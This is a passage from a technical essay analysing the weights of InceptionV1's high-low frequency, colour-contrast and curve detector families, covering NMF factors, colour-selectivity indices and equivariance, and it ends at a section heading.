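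The threshold Konz and colleagues used may matter more than the accuracy. They kept only the top 0.001% of images because they needed a threshold this high to get images in which the frequency change was clearly present. Strong responses therefore clearly indicate a frequency change, but it is less certain what weaker ones indicate. *Curve Detectors* classified photographs at many levels of activation and found that the curve detectors' weak responses came from related things such as edges and angles. Schubert and colleagues report no such test for the high-low frequency detectors. They show convincingly what the neurons respond to most, but the weaker responses could still reflect a second function.

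### Two groups of inputs

A detector's direction could arise in two ways. Conv2d2 might already contain neurons that respond to oriented changes from fine to coarse texture, which mixed3a then refines, much as the network builds its later curve detectors from earlier ones. This is plausible because a handful of conv2d2 neurons respond to different textures on different sides. Alternatively, the inputs might respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and the direction might come entirely from the spatial arrangement of the detector's weights. Schubert and colleagues call these the equivariant→equivariant and invariant→equivariant hypotheses.

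The two hypotheses predict different weights. If the first is right, each detector should use inputs that already share its orientation, so the inputs should change from one detector to the next. If the second is right, all the detectors should use the same inputs, and only the spatial layout should rotate.

Schubert and colleagues began with a single detector, mixed3a 110. Most of its input neurons in conv2d2 fall into two groups. One group excites the detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. The rest of the family has the same split, with each detector's at its own angle. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups consist of the same neurons throughout the family. One group seems to respond to high-frequency textures in general, and the other to low-frequency ones. This arrangement is what the invariant→equivariant hypothesis predicts, and Olah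 and colleagues use the family as their introductory example of such a circuit.

The weights also resemble a classic filter from image processing. Within each column of the window they follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which reminded Schubert and colleagues of the Sobel filter. Engineers use that filter to find edges in brightness by subtracting one side of a small window from the other, with extra weight on the middle row:

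$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A high-low frequency detector resembles an edge detector, but it responds to a change in texture instead of brightness. Schubert and colleagues mention the resemblance only in passing, but it makes the neurons seem less unusual.

### The HF-factor and the LF-factor

To confirm the two groups, the researchers applied one-sided NMF to the weights of six detectors and extracted two channel factors. They did this twice, once for the inputs from conv2d2 and once for those from conv2d1, one layer further back. A feature visualisation of one factor shows a generic high-frequency texture, and that of the other a generic low-frequency one. Schubert and colleagues therefore named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. These are the amounts that the five leading input neurons contribute to each:

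| Input layer | Factor | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The scale of each factor is arbitrary, so the HF-factor's larger numbers do not mean that fine texture matters more. Comparing numbers within a row is more informative. In conv2d2, the fifth neuron of the HF-factor contributes 59% as much as the first, compared with 77% for the LF-factor, so the LF-factor's leading neurons contribute more evenly. The article omits the amounts for the other 187 channels of conv2d2, so the share of each factor that the five leading neurons account for is unknown.

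The conv2d1 results add some evidence to the conv2d2 results, though the two are not independent. The 3×3 convolution between these layers could have built each conv2d2 mixture from many different inputs in many different spatial patterns. Two components would then have described the conv2d1 weights badly, even if they described the conv2d2 weights well. A clean pair of components in conv2d1 suggests that the network already separates fine from coarse texture there. However, the conv2d1 calculation is rougher because it ignores one more ReLU.

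Even the conv2d2 weights require a larger approximation than the bottleneck's ReLU alone would require. In the design published by Szegedy and colleagues, a max-pooling step between conv2d2 and mixed3a takes the largest value in each 3×3 patch and halves the width and height of the grid, from 56 to 28 positions. Expanded weights have to ignore this step or replace it with a linear one, such as an average. This is probably less harmful for a texture than for a precisely placed line, because a texture tends to activate the same neurons throughout a region.

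A picture of fine texture could reflect a preference for one specific pattern, so the researchers also measured how the factors respond to a range of frequencies. Each test image contained only one frequency, because a factor has no boundary between frequencies to detect. The researchers varied the frequency and rotated the pattern. The responses depended on frequency and varied little with angle. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded more strongly to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. The small remaining effect of angle may come partly from the test images, which were built from cosine waves at right angles to each other and so look slightly different when rotated.

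These tuning curves cover fairly coarse patterns, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. A tenth is about 22 pixels if the patterns filled the network's usual 224-pixel input. The window sizes and strides in Szegedy and colleagues' table imply that a conv2d2 neuron covers only 19 pixels, so less than one full cycle of even the finest test pattern would fit within that area. The curves are good evidence that the two factors respond most strongly at opposite ends of this range, but they do not test textures as fine as fur or small print. The evidence for those textures comes from the feature visualisations and the photographs.

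### How the two factors make a detector

In the spatial factors, the HF-factor excites a detector in the area tuned to fine texture and inhibits it in the area tuned to coarse texture. The LF-factor does the reverse. Each map is nearly the negative of the other, and the two rotate together from one detector to the next. The mixtures need not change, because they respond in much the same way to texture at any orientation.

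A simplified detector with two positions shows how this works. Suppose the HF-factor has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the LF-factor has −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Suppose fine texture gives the HF-factor an activity of 3, coarse texture gives the LF-factor an activity of 2, and a blank region activates neither.

| Left | Right | From the HF-factor | From the LF-factor | Total |
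|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| coarse | fine | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| fine | fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fine | blank | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Uniform texture cancels out, whatever its frequency, and the ReLU turns the −5 for the reversed arrangement into zero. In the last row, fine texture beside a blank area also excites the detector, though less strongly. That fits the photograph of brushed metal beside a plain screen and Entezari and Bair's remark that blank and blurred regions are hard to tell apart. Fine texture on one side would be enough with a bias of zero, but with a bias of −4 only the first row would give a response, so the detector would need both kinds of texture. Schubert and colleagues do not discuss the biases of the real detectors.

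If the maps for the two mixtures were exact negatives of each other, the weights would have rank 1, with a single signed mixture, "fine minus coarse". The real maps are only close to this. In the simple case where the two mixtures share no input neurons and are equally strong, and their maps have a correlation (the cosine of the angle between them) of $-c$, the best single signed component accounts for $(1+c)/2$ of the squared weight, or 95% at a correlation of −0.9. Schubert and colleagues describe the maps as very close to symmetric but give no figure, so the weights may be nearer to one signed component than to two.

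The network may still need two components to run the circuit. A bottleneck channel also passes through a ReLU, so a channel that computed "fine minus coarse" would output zero wherever coarse texture dominates. The detector could then register the absence of fine texture on one side, but not the presence of coarse texture there. To pass on both, the bottleneck needs either a second channel that computes "coarse minus fine" or a bias large enough to keep the first channel above zero. This is a deduction from the architecture, as the article does not examine the bottleneck channels. One signed component in the weights is therefore compatible with two separate signals in the running network.

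### Inputs that do not fit neatly

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation misses some details. Their example is conv2d2 181, which already detects a contrast between textures. It has a spatial structure of its own, so it looks like the kind of input that the equivariant→equivariant hypothesis would predict. Its weights to the detector mixed3a 70 follow the layout of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. If mixed3a 70 used it as a ready-made contrast detector, the weights should instead form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. The researchers suggest that conv2d2 181 simply responds more strongly to high-frequency patterns. This example supports their account more than it damages it, because the detector does not seem to use conv2d2 181 for direction, even though it could. The slight positive bias would be a small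 detail that the mirrored maps miss.

The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, as do some of its members, such as conv2d2 123. Schubert and colleagues think this may be why the visualisations of the detectors show only greens and magentas on the high-frequency side. The "high-frequency" label therefore doesn't quite describe the factor, and the frequency tuning curves don't measure how much the colour preference affects responses to photographs.

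Small weights are harder to assess. The two groups of inputs emerged from the strongest weights, and although NMF uses all the weights, a least-squares fit depends mostly on the large ones. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a circuit's behaviour depends on the long tail of small weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks* (2026) gives some reason to take the tail seriously. When researchers removed parts of image classifiers, they found that low-weight neurons made a critical contribution as a group. The network never fully recovered from losing the top 10% of high-weight neurons, even after retraining, but the difficulty came mostly from the top 0.1%. These experiments measured the accuracy of whole networks, so they can't show whether small weights matter to this family.

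### Could the bottleneck have produced the two factors?

Schubert and colleagues raise the objection to their own finding that InceptionV1's bottleneck already factorises these weights. This would be decisive if the bottleneck had only two channels, because any group of neurons above it would then reduce to two shared mixtures, and the finding would describe the architecture rather than anything the network had learned.

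The actual bottleneck is much wider, with 96 channels in the 3×3 branch and 16 in the 5×5 branch. If the neurons are numbered from zero in the order of the branches in Szegedy and colleagues' table, neurons 0 to 63 belong to the 1×1 branch and 64 to 191 to the 3×3 branch. The detectors that the article discusses by number (70, 110, 112 and 136) would then all be in the 3×3 branch, so the relevant limit would be 96.

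With all fifteen detectors, the matrix would have 135 rows, and the bottleneck would cap its rank at 96, still far above the two factors that Schubert and colleagues extracted. Even the 16 channels of the narrower branch would allow a rank well above two.

The limit on rank does not fully answer the objection. Even if the architecture allows many mixtures, training might favour solutions with few when the weights are learned as a product of two convolutions. One check would be to factorise other families in the same branch, which share the same 96 channels. If they all reduced to two components, the bottleneck would be the likely cause. Schubert and colleagues reply that they recover similar factors in networks without this bottleneck. That is more convincing than the width alone, since it addresses the solutions training tends to produce as well as those the architecture permits.

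### The missing measurements

The 2021 articles report neither a reconstruction error nor an ablation, and neither do Konz and colleagues, who later worked with the same neurons. Without a reconstruction error, we can't tell whether the two factors account for all of the weight structure or only the largest part of it. NMF returns two factors whenever a researcher asks for two, and a pair that covers 60% of the squared weight can look as clean as a pair that covers 95%. *Visualizing Weights* is suitably careful in saying that two factors go a significant way towards explaining a large number of the detectors.

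An ablation would test whether the detectors need both factors. A researcher could delete only the LF-factor's part of the weights and show the network the same photographs. In the simplified detector above, the response to fine texture beside coarse texture would fall from 5 to 3 with a bias of zero, and from 1 to 0 with a bias of −4. If the real detectors behaved like the first case, they would mainly be detecting where fine texture stops, and the coarse component would only strengthen the response. If they behaved like the second, they would depend on both components, as their name implies.

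The experiment would not be difficult. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the Lucent library's PyTorch version of the network, with small changes to match the original model that the Circuits researchers studied. Anyone could edit the detectors' weights in that version and measure the result.

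## Colour families: hue, black and white, and their components

Besides the high-low frequency detectors, Voss and colleagues single out one other family as having few components. Its neurons respond to colour on one side and to black and white on the other, and they depend on simpler colour neurons in earlier layers. The first layer takes pixels as input, so its weights are simple enough to factorise by hand.

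### Colour axes in the first layer

A first-layer filter in InceptionV1 has 49 positions and three input channels, so its weights form a 49×3 matrix of rank at most three. Stacking a family's filters adds rows but no columns, so three components are enough for any set of neurons. Sharing them therefore does not distinguish a family from any other set. The number of colour axes a single filter needs is more informative.

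Take a window with a left and a right position, and let the columns stand for red, green and blue:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row (1, 1, −2) is a colour axis that runs from blue to yellow, since red and green light together make yellow. A yellow pixel (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) scores 1.2 on this axis and a blue pixel (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) scores −1.2. Every grey pixel scores 0 because the three weights sum to zero. The filter's total response to yellow on the left and blue on the right is 2.4. Uniform yellow gives no response because the spatial pattern sums to zero. This is a colour-contrast filter, and one axis describes it completely.

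Other filters need two terms:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first term detects an edge that is bright on the left, and the second responds more strongly to yellow than to blue anywhere in the window. The second term accounts for 12 of the 18 units of squared weight, or 67%. An approximation with one colour axis would keep the stronger response to yellow but lose the edge detection.

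Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, tested how well one colour axis per filter works. To speed up an ImageNet classifier with 96 first-layer filters, also 7×7, they applied SVD to each filter's matrix and kept only the largest term. They then sorted the 96 colour axes into a few equal-sized clusters and gave all the filters in a cluster the same axis.

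| Shared colour axes | Increase in test error with plain least squares | With errors weighted by image statistics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 16.1% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 24 | 1.43% | 0.4% | not given |

With 24 axes, only four filters share each one, and the error hardly rises. One axis per filter is therefore nearly enough for this network, and most of the added error with four axes comes from making 24 filters share each axis. The weighted fit does much better than plain least squares, probably because the three channels of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so an error in the grey direction changes the output more than an equal error in hue.

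In more recent work, Schönfeld and colleagues adapted first-layer filters to hyperspectral images. Two components per filter gave better accuracy than one more often than not, while a third generally brought no further gain. However, they tested how many spatial patterns to keep for a new task, not how many axes the original colours need.

The training images also limit which axes a filter can have. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) examined a face-recognition network trained on grey images stored in three identical channels. Every filter had the same values for red, green and blue, so each is a spatial pattern times the grey axis (1, 1, 1) and has rank one.

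### Colour contrast and centre-surround

The first layer of every vision model that the Circuits researchers examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Some networks also have filters for plain patches of colour. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* measured the filters of a two-stream version of AlexNet with one index for colour and another for orientation. One filter preferred red, responded best to a uniform patch, and scored 0.994 for colour and 0.027 for orientation. Another scored 0.001 for colour and 0.770 for orientation.

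The mixture depends on the network's task. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained to distinguish natural photographs from artificially coloured ones. Almost all of its first-layer filters are sensitive to colour and have no apparent orientation.

Vision scientists call a cell colour-opponent if some colours excite it and others inhibit it. A double-opponent cell responds to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to uniform colour, like the yellow–blue filter above. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, point out that a neuron with two preferred hues on opposite sides of the colour wheel is not necessarily opponent, because both hues might excite it. To show that it is opponent, one must also find colours that push its response below the baseline.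 They built this test into an automatic classification and trained 2,490 networks under nine sets of conditions. In networks with a narrow second layer, almost all the neurons in that layer were opponent in both colour and space, and those in the next layer were non-opponent. InceptionV1 may not show the same pattern, because its narrow layers come later and in parallel branches, but the result shows that architecture affects where colour opponency appears in a network.

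Colour opponency also depends on the training images. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that randomly shuffling the colour channels of the input removed colour opponency completely but left spatial opponency in place. Training on images in another colour space, CIELAB, barely changed the number of double-opponent neurons. Together, these results suggest that networks learn colour opponency from regularities in the colours of photographs, regardless of the colour space.

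*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. Sparse coding describes each input with as few active units as possible. Applied to the colours of natural scenes, it produced separate units for black and for white, and units for opposite hues that were rarely active together, although the model's design did not require them to exclude each other. The inputs were single colours with no spatial layout, so this work may help explain why networks have colour axes, but not how they arrange colours in space.

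In InceptionV1, colour-contrast neurons vary in both hue and angle, and the two are connected. Olah and colleagues note that moving half-way round the colour wheel has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees. For a filter with a single colour axis $\mathbf{v}$ and a spatial pattern $\mathbf{s}$ that changes sign when rotated half-way, this follows from the algebra:

$$\mathbf{s}\,(-\mathbf{v})^{\mathsf T} = (-\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}$$

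Swapping yellow and blue in a filter reverses its colour axis and produces the same filter as swapping left and right, which reverses its spatial pattern. A family that covers every angle therefore needs only half the colour wheel.

Colour-contrast neurons continue through the first five layers. From conv2d2 onwards there are also colour centre-surround neurons, which respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. Olah and colleagues find them as late as the seventh or eighth layer. One of their circuits combines green–purple contrast neurons at several angles into a centre-surround neuron. To detect green surrounded by purple, a neuron can use a contrast detector at each edge of the centre. The detector at the left edge has purple on its left and green on its right, the one at the right edge is its mirror image, and so on around the circle. Because the circuit covers every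 angle, its output doesn't depend on angle.

### Detecting the absence of colour

Colour-contrast neurons before mixed3a compare one hue with its near-complement, while many colour neurons from mixed3a on compare a colour with the absence of colour. The simplest example is a black-and-white detector in mixed3a whose large weights are almost all negative and come from neurons that respond to colour. The Circuits researchers therefore describe it roughly as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

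No single first-layer filter can do this. If a filter gives yellow a lower total than a grey of equal brightness, it must give the complementary blue a higher total, because its total is linear in the pixel values. The ReLU gets around this problem. Let $d$ be a pixel's score on the yellow–blue axis. One neuron outputs $\max(0, d)$ for yellow and another outputs $\max(0, -d)$ for blue, and their sum is $|d|$. A neuron in the next layer with a bias of $b$ and a weight of −1 from each of them responds with

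$$r = \max\big(0,\; b - \max(0,d) - \max(0,-d)\big) = \max(0,\; b - |d|)$$

With $b = 1$, the response is 1 for grey and 0 for any yellow or blue whose score is at least 1 away from grey's. A reddish pixel such as (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) gives the same response as grey, since its score on this axis is also 0. Hues form a circle, and each colour neuron of this kind responds to a little less than half of it. Two opposite neurons therefore leave gaps between them. Three evenly spaced neurons cover the whole circle, so a detector of this kind needs at least three.

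The bias has to be positive in this simple scheme, because negative weights can't raise the total above zero. Such a neuron would also respond to a blank grey wall, unless the real detector's few positive weights make it require texture. The Circuits researchers suggest that detecting greyscale photographs may help classification, because such photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. They mention a later neuron that detects black-and-white portraits.

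### The colour factor and the black-and-white factor

The neurons that separate black and white from colour are also sensitive to direction. Their circuit, which Olah and colleagues present alongside the one for high-low frequency detectors, has a generic colour factor and a black-and-white factor. Each detector places the two factors on opposite sides. This layout rotates from one detector to the next, while the inputs, according to Olah and colleagues, mostly stay the same.

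A generic colour factor suits one-sided NMF well, because a positive mixture of red, green, yellow and blue neurons works like the OR in the formula above. The factor does not depend on the particular hue, and the detectors differ only in angle.

It is less clear what the black-and-white factor contains. If both factors are mixtures of conv2d2 neurons, this one probably does not consist of black-and-white detectors, because the Circuits researchers first find those in mixed3a. It may consist of neurons that detect edges or textures regardless of colour. It would then respond to both black-and-white detail and coloured detail with the same pattern of light and dark. A list of the factor's leading neurons would answer this, but neither article gives one.

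The detectors might work without the second factor. A colour factor with a positive weight on the right and an equal negative weight on the left already responds to colour beside grey and ignores uniform colour. The second factor would help if the detectors need something black and white on the left, such as text or a grey texture, rather than an empty area.

### A black-and-white centre: mixed3b 208

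The next layer combines these detectors. Neuron 208 in mixed3b responds to black and white in the centre, and *Visualizing Weights* uses it as an example of what expanded weights can show. Its inputs include several of mixed3a's detectors for black and white against colour, and the article includes a diagram of the five neurons with the strongest weights. The diagram shows that neuron 208 assembles one-sided detectors into a ring. Voss and colleagues also compute expanded weights back to conv2d2 and use factorisation to sort the eighteen strongest into two rows. These weights show that the combined effect is to detect an absence of colour in the centre.

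A simplified version shows how this happens. Place four detectors around a central position, one for each side. Each has a weight of +1 for colour at its outer position and −1 for colour at the centre. If neuron 208 gives all four a weight of 1, the expanded weights from the colour factor are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outer weights stay separate, while the four inhibitory weights all fall on the centre and add up. Colour in the centre therefore inhibits the neuron four times as strongly as colour at any one side excites it.

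The expanded weights correctly show what the neuron responds to, but they overstate how strongly colour in the centre inhibits it, because they ignore the ReLU in mixed3a. Colour in the centre can reduce each detector's output to zero, but the ReLU stops it from going any lower. Suppose there is colour of strength 3 on the left and 1 in the centre, and none elsewhere. The expanded weights give 3 − 4 = −1, so the neuron should not respond. In the full calculation, the left detector outputs 3 − 1 = 2, and the other three output zero because the ReLU removes their negative totals. With no bias, the neuron receives 2 and responds.

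### Comparing the evidence with the frequency family

Much more evidence has been published on high-low frequency detectors than on the colour family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is a whole article on the detectors, while the colour family has a circuit diagram from Olah and colleagues and a few remarks in *Visualizing Weights*.

| Evidence | High-low frequency | Black and white against colour |
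|---|---|---|
| Leading neurons of each factor, with amounts | five per factor, for two input layers | none |
| Tuning curves of the detectors | angle and frequency ratio | none |
| Tuning curves of the factors | frequency and angle | none |
| Same two factors in other networks | three networks | none |
| Error of the fit | none | none |
| Effect of removing a factor | none | none |

The missing tuning curves matter most, because calling the colour factor "generic" implies that it should respond about equally to every hue. A good test would measure its response to plain patches of many hues, all equal in brightness and saturation. If it responds mostly to reds and yellows, "warm-colour factor" would be a better name, and the detectors would miss boundaries between grey and blue. A second test would measure the black-and-white factor's response to the same texture in grey and in colour, with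 the pattern of light and dark unchanged. The two-component account of this family is plausible and fits the circuits around it, but for now it is much closer to a hypothesis than the account of the frequency family is.

### What colour-selectivity indices measure

Other researchers have measured colour in trained networks without looking at circuits. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each neuron they collected up to 100 image patches that activated it most and averaged them, giving more weight to patches with stronger responses. Then they found the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which the colours of this average image vary most, and measured its angle from the brightness axis $\mathbf{b}$:

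$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The index runs from 0, when the average image varies only between dark and light, to 1, when its main variation is purely in colour. By this measure, 40% of neurons in the first layer are colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016) had already reported such a decline with depth in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, using an earlier index.

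VGG-M relies on colour. When Rafegas and colleagues converted a subset of ImageNet to grey, the network's top-choice error on those images rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Part of this rise may have occurred because the network was not trained on grey images. Rafegas and colleagues also found that the neurons' preferred colours match colour biases in ImageNet, which is another reason to check whether InceptionV1's generic colour factor treats all hues alike.

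Averaging works poorly for neurons that respond to any strong colour, because their best patches have many different hues and the average is greyish. Rafegas and colleagues intend these neurons to get low scores, because they want to measure selectivity for a specific colour. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* notes the underlying assumption that the average patch has the same colour properties as the neuron's weights.

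Other definitions avoid the averaging. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) takes a neuron's 100 best patches and measures how much its activation changes when they turn grey. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, call a unit colour-sensitive if its average activation differs significantly between colour and grey images. The three definitions should give different answers for the neurons in this section:

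| Neuron responds to | Index from the average patch | Change in the best patches | Change in average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hue | high | high | yes |
| any strong colour | low | high | yes |
| black and white only | low | low | yes |

These are predictions from the definitions, not measurements. If they are right, the figures for VGG-M leave out both kinds of input that the black-and-white circuits depend on, and more than 40% of neurons in the first layer and more than 20% in later layers use colour in some way. The predictions would be easy to check in InceptionV1, since the Circuits researchers have already catalogued its black-and-white neurons.

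*Color in Visual-Language Models* applies its index to the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It suggests that learning to read text in images may have turned some colour-selective neurons into neurons for patterns. Though speculative, this is a reason not to assume that colour families look the same in newer models with different training.

Colour and shape also become harder to separate with depth. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) describes opponent colour axes in the early stages, a wide range of single hues beyond the first layer, and neurons for coloured objects and object parts deeper still. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* tested this in AlexNet with 50 objects in 12 colours each. The pattern of similarities among the 12 colours was much the same for different objects in the first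 layer, but differed substantially from object to object near the output. Generic colour factors are therefore most likely to work in early layers, where a colour has nearly the same effect whatever shape it appears on.

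## Why some families need few components and others many

The number of channel factors a family needs depends largely on whether its input neurons respond in much the same way at any angle. The high-low frequency detectors and the neurons that separate black and white from colour both take most of their input from such neurons. Many other families do not. For example, a curve detector in mixed3b takes input from earlier curve detectors in mixed3a, each with its own preferred angle.

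### Equivariance as a rule about weights

A function $f$ is equivariant under a set of transformations if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, Olah and colleagues take $x$ to be the image around one position and $f(x)$ to be the list of the ten responses there. In the equation, $g$ turns the image on the left side and reorders the list on the right. If the detectors are evenly spaced, a turn of 36 degrees moves each response one place along the list. Real families satisfy this only approximately. Some have no neuron for a particular angle, although *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports further curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. A member may also have slightly different connections from the rest.

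The weights follow a matching rule. Let $W_\theta[p,c]$ be the weight that the neuron with preferred angle $\theta$ gives to input channel $c$ at window position $p$. Turning everything by an angle $\alpha$ moves position $p$ to $R_\alpha p$. It also replaces channel $c$ with $\pi_\alpha(c)$, the channel that detects the same feature at the new angle. The rule is that the weight stays the same:

$$W_{\theta+\alpha}[R_\alpha p,\;\pi_\alpha(c)] = W_\theta[p,c]$$

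Equivariant networks follow this rule exactly by design. Olah and colleagues found that ordinary convolutional networks learn to follow it approximately, and they sort the resulting circuits into three types.

| Circuit | Inputs | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| invariant→equivariant | same response at every angle | one neuron per angle | textures to high-low frequency detectors |
| equivariant→invariant | one neuron per angle | same response at every angle | colour contrast to colour centre-surround |
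| equivariant→equivariant | one neuron per angle | one neuron per angle | early curves to later curves |

The same scheme works for changes of hue and for mirror images. In a later layer, two neurons detect a person beside an animal, one with the person on the left and the other with the person on the right. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side where it detects the person and inhibit it on the other side. Other detectors, mainly for dogs, do the opposite. The high-low frequency detectors have the same layout, except that they are related by rotation instead of reflection.

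### Invariant inputs keep the number of components small

If all the inputs are invariant, turning the image does not change which channel responds, so $\pi_\alpha(c) = c$. Suppose that $R$ products describe the weights of the neuron at angle zero, with spatial maps $s_r$ and channel factors $a_r$. The rule then gives the weights of every other member:

$$W_\theta[p,c] = \sum_{r=1}^{R} s_r[R_{-\theta}\,p]\; a_r[c]$$

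The angle appears only in the spatial maps. Every member of a family uses the same channel factors, so a family with a hundred orientations needs no more of them than a single neuron does. The high-low frequency detectors use two, the HF-factor and the LF-factor, so $R$ is two.

The spatial maps can share components too. Consider a map that is positive on one side and negative on the other, with a strength that varies as the cosine of the angle $\varphi$ around the centre. Turning it by $\theta$ gives

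$$g(r)\cos(\varphi-\theta) = \cos\theta\; g(r)\cos\varphi \;+\; \sin\theta\; g(r)\sin\varphi$$

where $g(r)$ depends only on the distance from the centre. The right-hand side is $\cos\theta$ times a horizontal map plus $\sin\theta$ times a vertical one. Two maps are therefore enough for every angle. Engineers call such filters steerable, and *Filter Banks*, a textbook chapter on computer vision, gives the slope of a smooth bump as the simplest example. The Sobel filter, which the high-low frequency detectors resemble, has exactly this cosine form on its nine positions. An equal mixture of its horizontal and vertical versions gives the diagonal one:

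$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\sqrt2\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&-1\\0&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the fifteen detectors were all equally strong and the LF map were the exact negative of the HF map, steering would reduce their two-mixture description from 654 numbers to 417. Those 417 are 384 for the two mixtures, 18 for the two maps and 15 angles, one for each detector.

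This is an idealisation, because a map with a sharper dividing line than a cosine needs more than two basis maps, and Gabor filters cannot be steered exactly. Schubert and colleagues do not report how well two maps would fit their fifteen detectors. But the error can't be very large in a 3×3 window. If a map reverses its sign under a half-turn, its centre must be zero and its other eight weights form four opposite pairs, so four basis maps are enough to build any such map. The number of channel factors does not depend on how well steering works.

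### Curves built from curves

When the inputs have preferred angles, each output neuron needs a different selection of inputs. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, spaced 90 degrees apart. Each later detector is excited by the early detector at its own angle and inhibited by the one at the opposite angle. Both effects act along the tangent of the curve, so the spatial layout of the weights also rotates from one neuron to the next. They chose these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so other curve detectors will follow the pattern less neatly.

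The inhibition probably removes "echoes", which are weak responses to curves 180 degrees away from a detector's preferred angle. *Curve Detectors* reports that the curve detectors in mixed3a have echoes and those in mixed3b do not. Suppose each early detector responds with 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite one. A later detector that weights the early detector for its own curve by +1 and the one for the opposite curve by −1 then receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for its own curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite curve, which the ReLU turns into zero.

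To count the components, take only the weights at the centre of the window, with the four later detectors as rows and the four early ones as columns:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry depends only on the difference between the two angles, so each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix. Its rank follows from the discrete Fourier transform, which writes the first row $w$ as a sum of waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle. The strength of wave $m$ among $n$ angles is

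$$\lambda_m=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1} w_d\, e^{-2\pi i m d/n}$$

and the rank is the number of these coefficients that are not zero. Here $w = (1, 0, -1, 0)$ and the coefficients are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the rank is two. The mixtures (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are enough for all four detectors. They are a cosine and a sine sampled every 90 degrees, so this is the steering formula again, applied to input neurons instead of window positions.

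Both mixtures contain negative amounts, which one-sided NMF forbids in channel factors. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that an exact one-sided factorisation needs either as many components as the rank or one more. The smaller number is enough only if all the non-zero columns lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. $C$ contains the negative of each of its columns, and no such plane can have both a column and its negative on the same side. One-sided NMF therefore needs three components.

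Their construction gives the channel factors (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). These reproduce the weights exactly, but they treat four equivalent angles unequally. A researcher who looked at their feature visualisations would see overlapping pairs of curves and might look for a meaning that the pairing doesn't have.

Stacking the positive and negative parts avoids this problem but does not reduce the number of factors. Each row of $C$ has one positive entry and one negative entry, so each row of the stacked matrix selects a single input neuron. Four factors are therefore necessary, and each is one of the original early curve detectors. If the Circuits researchers did separate the signs, as their description suggests, applying the method to these curves would have returned the original neurons.

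### The rest of the window

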